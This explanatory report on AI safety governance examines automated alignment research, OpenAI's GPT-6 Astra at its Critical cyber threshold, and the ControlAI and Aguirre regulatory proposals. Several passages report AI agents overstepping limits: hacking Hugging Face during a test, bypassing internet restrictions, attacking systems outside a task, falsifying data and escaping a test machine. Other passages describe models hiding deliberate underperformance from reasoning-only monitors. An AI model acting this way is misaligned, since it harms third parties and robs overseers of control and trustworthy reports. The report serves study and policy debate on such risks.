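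AEI, an American think tank, argues more broadly that engineering has always worked this way. It draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's view that societies become safer by finding and correcting mistakes, since each correction makes the next one easier. It notes that measured misalignment fell sharply in 2025 while models became more capable, though it leaves open whether this can continue. The trend is evidence against the idea that more capable models are bound to be less aligned.

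This defence runs into the one-attempt problem once people can no longer correct a model. Deliberate searching helps more, because it could reveal a dangerous tendency in a weaker model, but a model organism contains only a failure that somebody thought of. A forecaster trained on past generations of models would also do worst when a new ability produced an unprecedented kind of failure, which is the case advocates of a halt fear most.

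### Whether safety research speeds up as much

Safeguards could improve quickly and still fall behind AI capabilities. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which better AI speeds up AI development and one in which it speeds up the work of making AI safe. If the first loop accelerates while slow, scarce human researchers hold back the second, he expects disaster unless developers restrain themselves.

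Capability research has an advantage because a machine can often check its success by a number, such as a test score. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to accelerate scientific fields that rely on reasoning or simulation much more than those that need slow experiments, and they expect human decisions to lag behind both. Chen and colleagues foresee a similar problem in their own work. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. But some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked on a task for days, and testing each fix would then take far longer.

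A hypothetical example shows how much the work left at human speed limits the overall speedup. Suppose AI makes 90% of the work in capability research ten times faster and leaves the rest at human speed. Capability research then takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, so it runs about 5.3 times faster. If AI can speed up only half of safety research by the same factor, because the other half is human judgement, safety research takes 0.55 of the original time and runs about 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did its half instantly, safety research would only double in speed.

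Nobody knows the real proportions, and Carlsmith gives reasons to expect a smaller difference. Developers who want AI to do capability research face many of the same problems, since a model that cheats on its tests or flatters its users also does poor engineering work. They have a commercial reason to solve these problems, and the solutions should help safety research. Alignment experiments also often need less computing power than capability experiments. But he adds that developers can usually try again after a mistake in capability research ruins a training run, while a mistake in a safety case might be irreversible.

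*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, is more doubtful, although it also supports using AI for this research. It rejects the view that current models are aligned well enough to take over the research, arguing that progress will take many rounds of experiments and that companies will meanwhile keep giving AI riskier work, including capability research.

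Developers can also shift the balance toward safety by giving safety research more people and computing power, as OpenAI promised to do in 2023, or by delaying the next model until the safety work catches up. Carlsmith considers such restraint extremely important even if automated research works, so his argument is compatible with proposals to slow development. He argues only against relying on a long global pause, which he doubts will happen.

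### Ten handovers

The risks of this method compound with each generation, as they do for oversight. Suppose that moving from today's models to superintelligence takes ten handovers, where each generation of AI helps to align the next. Suppose also that each handover independently has a 90% chance of success, and that one failure ruins the whole sequence. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

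The assumption that one failure ruins everything is the harshest part of this calculation. If people can catch an error and repair it before the flawed model helps to build its successor, the failure does no lasting damage. Let r be the chance that they do so. Each handover then goes permanently wrong only 0.1 × (1 − r) of the time, and the chance that all ten succeed is

(1 − 0.1 × (1 − r))^10

| Errors caught and repaired | Chance that all ten handovers succeed |
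|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

Repairing errors makes a great difference, and it is the defenders' best answer to the arithmetic. Carlsmith stresses that people would not have to hand over control completely, since they could follow the research as it happens and step in when they saw a problem. But catching nine errors out of ten still leaves a 10% chance of failure, and Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

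Taking smaller steps helps less than one might expect. If each of ten handovers is split into two steps, each with a 95% chance of success, all twenty steps succeed about 36% of the time. Smaller steps help only if the risk per step falls by a larger factor than the number of steps rises, or if errors become easier to repair.

Reliability would probably change along the way too. If it rose steadily from 90% at the first handover to 99% at the tenth, all ten would succeed about 57% of the time, and most errors would happen early, when the models are weak and people can still correct them. If it fell from 99% to 90%, the overall success rate would be the same, but errors would become most common when repair is least likely to work. The argument that safeguards will keep pace assumes that reliability will rise.

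Assuming independence is also a simplification, and dropping it could raise or lower the estimated chance of success. If a single unknown factor decided whether every handover succeeded, all ten would succeed or fail together, and the chance of success would be 90%. Within each handover, however, weaknesses shared by the checks make failure more likely. Three independent checks that each miss one error in ten would all miss the same error one time in a thousand, but if they rely on the same mistaken assumption, they could all miss it one time in ten.

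Bowkis and colleagues expect this kind of overlap because AI systems from one developer share training data, methods and sometimes weights. In the August study, Claude models did the research, approved the code, looked for cheating and scored the Petri conversations. Using models from several developers, or tools that inspect a model's internal workings, would probably reduce the overlap. However, models trained on much the same data may still share blind spots.

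### What would show safeguards keeping pace

The repair rate matters most in this calculation, and researchers could measure something close to it. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Developers could repeat this with each new generation of models. If the checkers' success rate held steady or rose even though the agents hiding the errors were more capable than the systems helping to find them, safeguards would be keeping pace on this task. If the rate fell, they would be falling behind, however well the models scored on known failures.

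Repeating the Opus 4.8 experiment under harder conditions would also help. The automated researcher should be much weaker than the model it aligns. Outsiders should score the result on failures the researcher was never told about, then test the model again after further training on other tasks, since Chen and colleagues did not check whether their improvements last. If the gap in safety stayed small as the gap in capability grew, that would be good evidence for the defenders.

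Developers could also publish which failures they had predicted in each new model, which they found in testing, and which appeared only in use. A growing share of unpredicted failures would count against the claim that safeguards are keeping pace. Release delays are harder to interpret. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed alignment tests, which suggests that alignment had fallen behind the model's capability, but also that the tests were still good enough to detect this.

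*Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that early successes could make people complacent and leave little margin if the method suddenly fails. A few good results would therefore not justify a handover to much stronger systems, and a decline in the checkers' success rate might appear too late for people to respond. That favours agreeing beforehand on how low the rate may fall before development stops, while the models are still weak enough for people to correct.

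## GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI set itself a stopping point, based on dangerous abilities rather than failing safeguards, long before any model came near it. GPT-6 Astra reached that point in the summer of 2026, when it became the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, the highest threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Within four weeks of first suspecting that Astra had reached Critical, OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, judged them sufficient and begun releasing the model.

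The threshold concerned the ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach it. The model can find and exploit unknown software flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

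### From the Hugging Face breach to the release

The events began when a large group of OpenAI's agents, running on other models, broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 while taking a hacking test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

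Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had monitored the internal work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), later tests indicated that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach.

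The company had already paused one model that summer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for very long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and then let some staff use the model again.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI went further and stopped its most capable models from running code or using the internet in its research clusters, then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

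On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical threshold. Astra had taken no part in the breach. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. Automated monitors look for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access, and OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor raising a concern. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

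OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and formally placed Astra at Critical on 1 September. The strongest evidence came from trials in which the company's security experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to find new flaws in a web browser and turn them into a working attack. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke the defences of an operating system within 12 hours.

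OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports more mixed results from outside testers. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Whether Astra met the definition of Critical depended partly on what counts as "hardened". To its credit, OpenAI took the more cautious view, even though this made the release harder to justify.

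OpenAI began releasing Astra to the public on 3 September. It restricted the model's most dangerous skills and at first offered advanced cyber work only to a small group of testers. Astra's standard version completed 2.4% of requests for working demonstrations of how to exploit a flaw, compared with 92% for users of Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders.

### What the framework required

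The framework in force dated from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) had confirmed in May that it remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that at Critical, safeguards have to be sufficient during development, not only before release. The halt clause described earlier serves this purpose.

Development of Astra never stopped completely. On 18 August some training and testing met the new requirements and continued, while a significant number of other tasks remained on hold. On a strict reading, this breached the halt clause, because OpenAI was still writing the requirements. OpenAI could reply that the clause applied only once a model had reached Critical. On 7 August the company merely could not rule out that Astra had done so, and by 1 September it considered the safeguards ready.

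That reply is consistent with the text, but it shows a weakness in the rule. If a company makes the formal finding only after its safeguards are ready, a clause that stops work until they are ready never takes effect. OpenAI acted on its suspicion, and the partial pause was probably more useful than a complete but late one. But OpenAI itself decided when the threshold applied, what the safeguards had to achieve and whether they achieved it.

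OpenAI wrote its published requirements for isolating research systems after the breach, and it was still putting them into effect when it suspected that Astra was Critical. A developer under pressure to release a finished model has a reason to set a standard that the model can meet. There's no evidence that OpenAI did so deliberately, but no outsider could check, because the company published only a summary of the report on which its Safety Advisory Group and leadership relied. It kept the rest private partly because some details would help attackers.

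*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) objected that OpenAI's policy permitted good practice without ensuring it. The events of 2026 partly support this objection. OpenAI did a good deal to reduce the risk, at considerable cost, but much of this came from decisions it made that summer rather than from rules it had already published.

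### Better behaved and harder to monitor

OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra attacking something unprompted. OpenAI has better evidence on misuse than on unprompted attacks.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, uses separate programs to check what it writes, and restricts suspicious accounts. On a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusal alone would not be enough, because an attacker with an independent 8.5% chance of success on each attempt would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. Four outside companies tested all these safeguards together, with more information about them than ordinary users have, and none found a way round the safeguards that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.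 OpenAI's own searches did find some, which it then addressed. It expects that others will always exist and aims to make them hard to find.

The second danger depends on alignment, and Astra did much better than its predecessor in OpenAI's alignment tests. One test used hacking problems so hard that a model might resort to attacking the surrounding test equipment, as had happened in July. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to do so in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, monitors flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. At Astra's rate, a widely used model would still produce about 6,300 serious flags over ten million such tasks.

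The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a less reassuring result. It simulated hacking tests in which Astra appeared to have internet access by accident, to see whether the model would attack systems outside the task. In the first results, which OpenAI published with the release, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. AISI reported a further comparison on 28 September, covered in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026). With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra completed an unrequested attack on the supply chain, meaning software that other programs depend on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so no real systems were at risk.

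So Astra looks safer than Sol in OpenAI's tests and more dangerous in AISI's. This may be because Astra often suspects it is in a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, AISI's figures overstate the danger. But the same suspicion could make OpenAI's figures too favourable, since a model that recognises a test of obedience has a reason to obey. AISI notes that in real incidents, models from other developers wrongly described their surroundings as simulated before taking unauthorised actions. A model that attacks only when it believes it is in a test could therefore still attack real systems.

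Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given its awareness of being tested and the short time available.

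Monitoring is supposed to help when such tests are inconclusive, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's monitorability had fallen. Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Astra writes less of this reasoning, leaves out incriminating details more often, and is far better at controlling what the reasoning looks like. The table compares the two models on the main tests of behaviour and monitorability.

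| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked surrounding test equipment during very hard hacking problems | 55.4% | 0% |
| Kept looking for a way round a restriction after a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked outside systems in AISI's later simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Showed awareness of being tested in simulated coding work | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Followed instructions about how its reasoning should look, in reasoning of medium length | 16.1% | 60.9% |
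| Length of mathematics problem, in human working time, solved half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Monitor reading only the reasoning caught deliberate underperformance by a model told to hide it | nearly 100% | below 11% |

The last row matters for capability thresholds because a model that deliberately did badly on the tests could appear to be below one. Astra did this when OpenAI instructed it to, and there is no sign that it did so otherwise. But OpenAI writes that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

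Monitors that also see a model's actions do much better. In OpenAI's simulations of sabotage inside the company, a specialised monitor with access to everything missed almost nothing. Astra also seemed unable to hide long, difficult reasoning inside innocent text, so it would have trouble concealing a plan that needed much thought. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice was less reliable, because Astra sometimes avoided triggering its most urgent alerts. OpenAI also warns that a harmful action could occur before the monitor for outside users intervenes.

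OpenAI's main reason for releasing Astra despite the fall in monitorability was that the model was better aligned. But in the simulation of coding work, OpenAI identified misbehaviour partly by reading the model's reasoning, so some of the evidence for better alignment depends on monitorability. If Astra reveals less in its reasoning, some of the fall in flags may reflect misbehaviour that the monitor could no longer detect. This can't explain the whole improvement, since the test with the surrounding equipment measured actions. Still, a developer can't fully make up for weaker monitoring with evidence of alignment that it obtained by monitoring.

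OpenAI says it will not accept a further fall beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. This limit would usefully supplement thresholds based on dangerous abilities, because it would stop development when a safeguard failed. OpenAI has not yet said where the limit lies.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs bypassed restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that by 25 September the company had said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated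 Press, 2026) links the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

Three days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had abandoned a planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had described staying within those limits as one of Astra's main improvements on earlier models, so the gain did not carry over reliably to the next version.

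The September incident weakens the claim that safeguards were sufficient more than July's does. The framework requires protection during development at the Critical threshold, and OpenAI had restarted its largest run in August on the basis that new security requirements were in place. A little over three weeks later, a restriction on a training run failed. The breach was minor compared with July's, and OpenAI stopped the run, which suggests that its response had improved. But OpenAI then had to halt much of its work because the controls it had used to justify passing the threshold were inadequate.

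### Safety cases for training

On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to make a safety case before a frontier training run continues. Safety cases, as described in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), usually concern deployment. Making one for training is harder because the model is still changing, so evidence about the current version has to support a claim about what the model will become before the next check.

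OpenAI's proposal covers alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, the developer would have to show that the model is unlikely to attempt something harmful during training. Containment would have to keep an attempt from reaching the outside world, even if the model attacks the systems around it. For monitoring, the developer would have to show that people would notice an attempt and be able to stop it in time.

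If the three are independent, the chance of a harmful escape in a run is

a × c × m

where a is the chance that the model makes a serious attempt, c the chance that containment fails, and m the chance that monitoring does not stop it in time. With invented values of 1%, 5% and 10%, the result is 0.005%, or one run in 20,000. If any model able to defeat containment could also avoid the monitors, m would be 100% whenever containment failed, and the chance would rise tenfold to one in 2,000. A good safety case would therefore need evidence that the layers fail for different reasons, as well as evidence about each one.

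Some of this evidence exists for a model like Astra. OpenAI has begun continuously testing its containment by having its models attack it. In one such exercise, Astra broke into 10 of 22 pieces of software modelled on components that OpenAI uses internally, while Sol broke into one. OpenAI points out that its security also relies on further barriers around these components. The result is still useful to a safety case because it shows how quickly a layer of security can weaken from one model to the next.

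Monitoring depends on speed as well as detection. OpenAI's target allows up to an hour between a monitor's first alert and a pause, which is short compared with the 12 to 29 hours that Astra needed for its most impressive attacks. A system that worked a hundred times faster could finish them in about 7 to 17 minutes, before the hour was up. The developer could let the monitors stop work automatically and accept more false alarms, but the monitors would then have to interpret a much stronger model's behavior well enough to act without human review.

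For a superintelligence, c and m might both be close to 100%, in which case the chance of an escape would be close to a, and the safety case would rest almost entirely on alignment. Nobody could test its containment against an attacker of equal ability unless they had already built one. Alignment is also the part for which the evidence weakens most as models improve, since a stronger model is better at recognising tests and could more easily hide a bad result. Theoretical knowledge of how training shapes a model's aims might make up for this, but a record of successful tests on weaker models probably would not.

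A developer might argue that it could make the case for a superintelligence in steps, by stopping training at regular points, testing the model, and continuing only to the next point. This works as long as the model at each point is weak enough to contain and the next one is not much stronger. The safety case would need to forecast how much capability the next round of training might add. If the forecast were badly wrong, the developer would find out only after training a model that the safety case did not cover.

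The requirement would also mean little if the developer judged its own case. OpenAI's internal process for Astra already had many of the elements, including a threat analysis, a safeguards report and a committee review, but in August it lacked an independent reviewer with the power to refuse. Such a reviewer would need access to the confidential report and enough expertise to find faults in it.

### Two readings of the outcome

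Supporters of graduated safety levels can point out that the threshold changed OpenAI's behaviour before release. The company paused profitable work, accepted a large increase in computing costs, tested the model's defences and restricted its most dangerous skills. A terminal halt would have kept Astra from the defenders who now use it to find flaws, and would have added little protection if another company had soon released a similar model. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that OpenAI was prepared to hold back a model that failed its tests.

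On the other reading, the threshold failed when a model reached it. Development was supposed to halt under the rule, but it partly continued. The company then designated the model, approved its own safeguards and released the model two days later, knowing that one of its three safeguards had become weaker. Advocates of a prohibition can say they predicted this, since a company with a valuable model will usually find its safeguards good enough.

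The first reading is more convincing on misuse. Outside testers failed to break the full set of protections, and OpenAI could withhold a particular skill from most users. The second is more convincing on the danger that a model acts against its developer's wishes. The evidence on that danger was ambiguous, OpenAI resolved it in favour of release, and the September pause followed within weeks. The Critical threshold seems to have worked as a trigger for better safeguards but not as a limit, since OpenAI's leadership still decided whether to go on, and did so after the model was built.

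Some of this is a fault of the framework and could be corrected without a permanent ban. OpenAI could publish the standard for each threshold before training a model that might reach it, let an outside body decide whether the model had met that standard, and name the results that would prevent release. The argument for a terminal halt also requires showing that no such rules would hold, or that no safeguard would be good enough even if they did. A single case in which a company wrote and judged its own rules can't establish either claim. It does strengthen the claim about competition, because the company's commitments left it a way to continue and it used it.

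### One dangerous skill and general superintelligence

OpenAI's classification makes it fairly clear that Astra is not a superintelligence. The company treats Astra as High, not Critical, for biological and chemical weapons. Astra fell below the indicative mark on all four current tests for Critical biological ability, three of which are new. For AI self-improvement, it did not reach even High. It fixed or diagnosed 78% of 41 real faults from OpenAI's own research, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days, but this was below OpenAI's mark for High.

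When a threshold covers a single skill, a developer can design safeguards for that skill. OpenAI could list the attacks it feared most, such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial machinery, or a break-in at financial institutions that cost billions of dollars, and then block the help Astra might give with each. Most customers never need that help, so blocking it takes little away from them. Nobody could make a similar list for a superintelligence. Its danger would come from general planning and problem-solving, the same abilities that would make it useful, so a developer could not withhold them from most users without withholding the product.

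Cyberattack is still more informative than most single skills, because containment and monitoring run on computers. A model that is extremely good at hacking weakens its developer's controls, whereas extreme skill at chemistry does not. Astra was therefore a modest test of whether developers can keep control of a system whose abilities threaten those controls. So far they can, with a great deal of effort, frequent pauses and some failures.

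Astra's case can cast doubt on safeguards for superintelligence more easily than it can support them. If safeguards struggle with a model that is exceptional at hacking but still makes ordinary mistakes elsewhere, they will probably struggle more with a system that has no such weaknesses. Even perfect containment of Astra would have been weak evidence that a superintelligence could be contained, because the containment might have depended on Astra's mistakes. OpenAI has since proposed separate limits for superintelligence, which would be unnecessary if its thresholds for individual skills were enough.

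## A Narrow Path and Keep the Future Human: safeguards below, prohibition above

OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards itself, after it had built the model. Two earlier plans would have governments judge a model's safeguards before training and, above a certain line, refuse permission however good they are. Both accept graduated safeguards for most AI but define the line differently. *A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in October 2024, would ban particular abilities in models of any size. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would ban all models above a certain size. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology.

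### Twenty years without superintelligence

ControlAI's plan has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries would pass laws and set up regulators to keep anyone from building a superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, Stability, they would create international institutions so that the rules survived rivalry between states and attempts by rogue developers to break them. Phase 2, Flourishing, is for developing the science of measuring intelligence and engineering powerful AI that stays under human control.

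Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, says in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* that planning for 20 years forces planners to ask whether each measure would hold for that long. He expects superintelligence within 3 to 15 years if nobody intervenes. He thinks governments might finish the work sooner than 20 years, but that such projects usually overrun. Other AI development would continue, and he expects it to automate most labour anyway.

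ControlAI has since turned Phase 0 into briefs for national lawmakers. One of them, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes making each country's AI safety institute an independent regulator with the power to enforce four prohibitions.

| Prohibition | What it rules out | Miotti's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks | Nobody knows how to control it |
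| AIs improving AIs | AI that improves or develops other AI, particularly systems people did not write by hand | Improvement at machine speed would outrun people and undo any limit they had set |
| Breakout | AI that can escape its assigned environment, or has outside access the regulator considers unsafe | Other safeguards are useless if the system can leave them behind |
| Unbounded AI | AI without a safety case about its dangerous abilities | Engineers should know how a system can fail before they build it |

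The regulator could withdraw an offender's licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges. ControlAI presents the four prohibitions as the unacceptable thresholds that governments agreed in Seoul to identify. The law would set these thresholds, whereas the companies at Seoul chose their own.

Developers would also need a licence for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and their application would have to include a plan for managing the risks, including shutdown procedures. Data centres faster than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need a licence too, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were. Roughly 100 H100 chips run at that speed, and they would take more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so a centre below the threshold could hardly complete a large run unnoticed. Companies building products on a licensed model would need an application licence, granted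 automatically if they added no significant abilities.

The briefs set no limit on computing power, so a developer with an approved plan could train a model of any size as long as it had none of the forbidden abilities. The full plan is stricter at the international stage. As Aguirre describes it, a single international body would then carry out all frontier development.

### Why the ban begins with precursors

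A government could instead allow everything short of superintelligence. Miotti objects that nobody would know when to stop, because nothing measures intelligence the way a thermometer measures temperature. Developers can predict that a model with ten times the computing power will be better, but not which abilities it will gain, and they may still be discovering new ones a year after training it. If the one-attempt problem is real, a regulator who waited to detect superintelligence before acting would be too late.

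Precursor capabilities also deserve separate bans because each one can make the other rules ineffective. Miotti compares a system that can break out to a prisoner who can open the cell door. A cap on computing likewise fails if an AI can design a successor that needs much less of it. He therefore treats the bans as necessary for any other safeguard to work.

Miotti gives an early example from September 2024, when OpenAI reported on tests of its model o1. A fault had made one of the tests, a hacking exercise, impossible to solve. By Miotti's account, o1 gained control of the virtual machine around the exercise, started a new copy of the exercise and solved that one. It did not leave the server, and Miotti accepts that people disagree about whether this was a breakout. The Hugging Face breach is much less open to dispute. Under ControlAI's rules, a regulator would have decided what happened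 next.

People could still stop the systems that produced these warnings, and the main attraction of banning precursors is that it lets governments act while that is still true. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, therefore urges governments to act now rather than wait for another warning shot.

But the rules need a way to find a precursor before it causes trouble, and Astra, when told to, could usually hide an ability from monitors that read only its reasoning. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* would leave this problem to developers by requiring them to demonstrate, before running an AI, that it will not use forbidden abilities.

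A model may have an ability it will not use, and ControlAI's texts differ on whether to forbid the ability to escape or only the escape itself. The regulator brief bars systems that are "able to escape", while *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the American government, requires only that they do not escape. Under the looser wording, OpenAI could argue that Astra's security and alignment keep its hacking skills in check, which is an ordinary argument about safeguards. The stricter wording would rule that argument out. For escape at least, the wording therefore determines whether the law is a prohibition or another graduated level.

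### What ControlAI would want to know first

Miotti thinks part of the missing knowledge is how to measure intelligence. He points out that temperature was also a vague notion until experimenters built scales for it. With a comparable science of intelligence, a developer could state before a training run what the system would and would not be able to do, much as bridge builders calculate how many cars a bridge can hold.

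Some AI systems already come close to satisfying the rule against unbounded AI. A program that has learned only to spot cancer in scans will not start hacking computers. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, far exceeds people at its task and does little else. Miotti believes developers could set bounds on general systems too. For example, they could show that a language model's training data contained no chemistry and that the model could not work it out from the rest, so it could not help with chemical weapons. That would count as a safety case under the rule. He is less hopeful about a full superintelligence, whose limits would be very hard to predict.

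A theory of this kind could be better grounds for lifting a ban than a record of good behaviour. Researchers could test it by forecasting the abilities of a somewhat larger model and checking the forecast, though a correct forecast would not prove that the theory held for a superintelligence.

The plan leaves unclear whether anyone could ever build a superintelligence. Miotti speaks of waiting until people know how to control it, which suggests a conditional prohibition. But Phase 2 aims for AI that serves as a tool, and he says this excludes superintelligence. ControlAI writes in its submission to the American government that no person, company or government should seek to develop one, and it makes no exception in case the science improves. The published conditions are suited to a return to powerful general AI, and they include no procedure for approving a superintelligence.

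### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre thinks the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence makes AI dangerous, and he takes the letters of AGI (artificial general intelligence) to stand for these three abilities. An AI is strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks without much human oversight, as a self-driving car does. It is strong in generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained for. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best and, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

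A system with one or two of these properties can be risky, but Aguirre thinks people can manage it. A system with all three could replace people outright and would be hard to supervise. His proposed safety standards therefore rise with the number of properties, and the amount of computing defines the top tier.

| Tier | Systems covered | Needed before training | Needed before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
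| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; may include an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below authorised levels, and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | National approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees the same limit on risk, and proof of cybersecurity, controllability, a permanent kill switch, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
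| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre expects regulation to take years, so he would first use the courts. Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent would be liable for any harm, even without fault, and executives could face criminal penalties for the worst negligence. A developer could avoid these rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or safe enough despite its power. He hopes companies would then avoid building full AGI until they could control it.

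### What the top tier forbids

RT-4 prohibits training or deploying a model that exceeds either limit, "pending international agreed lift of compute cap". Aguirre's table applies RT-4 to a model that "also" exceeds a limit, which could mean that it covers only systems already in RT-3. But elsewhere he describes the cap as a hard limit on the computing behind any AI model's output, so it would also cover a huge but harmless weather model.

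The limit on use would stop a developer from making up for a smaller model by running it on enormous amounts of hardware. About 100,000 H100s working as one system would run at 10²⁰ FLOP per second and reach the training cap in about 116 days.

No safety case, however good, can exempt a single model from these limits; the cap itself would have to change. Under Aguirre's scheme, an international agency, in discussion with the member states, could lower the cap as algorithms improved or raise it if that seemed safe. He gives provable safety guarantees as one example of a standard for raising it. The top tier is therefore a conditional prohibition, and the evidence needed to lift it is not yet settled.

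Aguirre's first step is for the United States to ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the cap, and to tell other countries that it may lift this pause if they refuse to join. The threat gives them a reason to agree, but it also means that the first version of the ban could end for a reason unrelated to safety.

Aguirre's tiers have become more demanding as models have improved. He counted GPT-4 as strong only in generality, which puts it in RT-1. GPT-6 Astra probably belongs in RT-3 or higher. It is clearly general, its results on software flaws and research faults probably make it strong in intelligence, and its long browser attack, for which staff gave it no ideas, meets his definition of strong autonomy.

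OpenAI would then have needed a national authority to approve its plan before training. Before release it would have needed a guaranteed bound on the risk of major harm, which is much more than the company claimed. Such a guarantee would have been very hard to give because Astra had become harder to monitor and OpenAI's test results disagreed with AISI's.

Whether Astra belongs in RT-4 depends on how much computation was used to train it, which OpenAI does not appear to have published. Aguirre set the cap in March 2025 just above any model trained by then, and the largest developers may well have passed it since. If Astra exceeds the cap, the table prohibits both training and deploying it, but Aguirre's suggested first step would halt only new training runs. Governments adopting the plan now would have to decide what to do with any models already above the cap, a problem that hardly existed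 when he wrote.

### Where the lines fall, and why

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban a new model trained with as much computation as DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. ControlAI's regulator would not require a training licence for such a model, though the four prohibitions would still apply. Aguirre's plan would permit about 250 times as much computation and assign the model a tier based on its abilities.

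| | ControlAI | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Main use of safeguards | Licences for large models and data centres | Four tiers with rising requirements |
| Forbidden | Four kinds of system, at any size | Any model above the computing caps |
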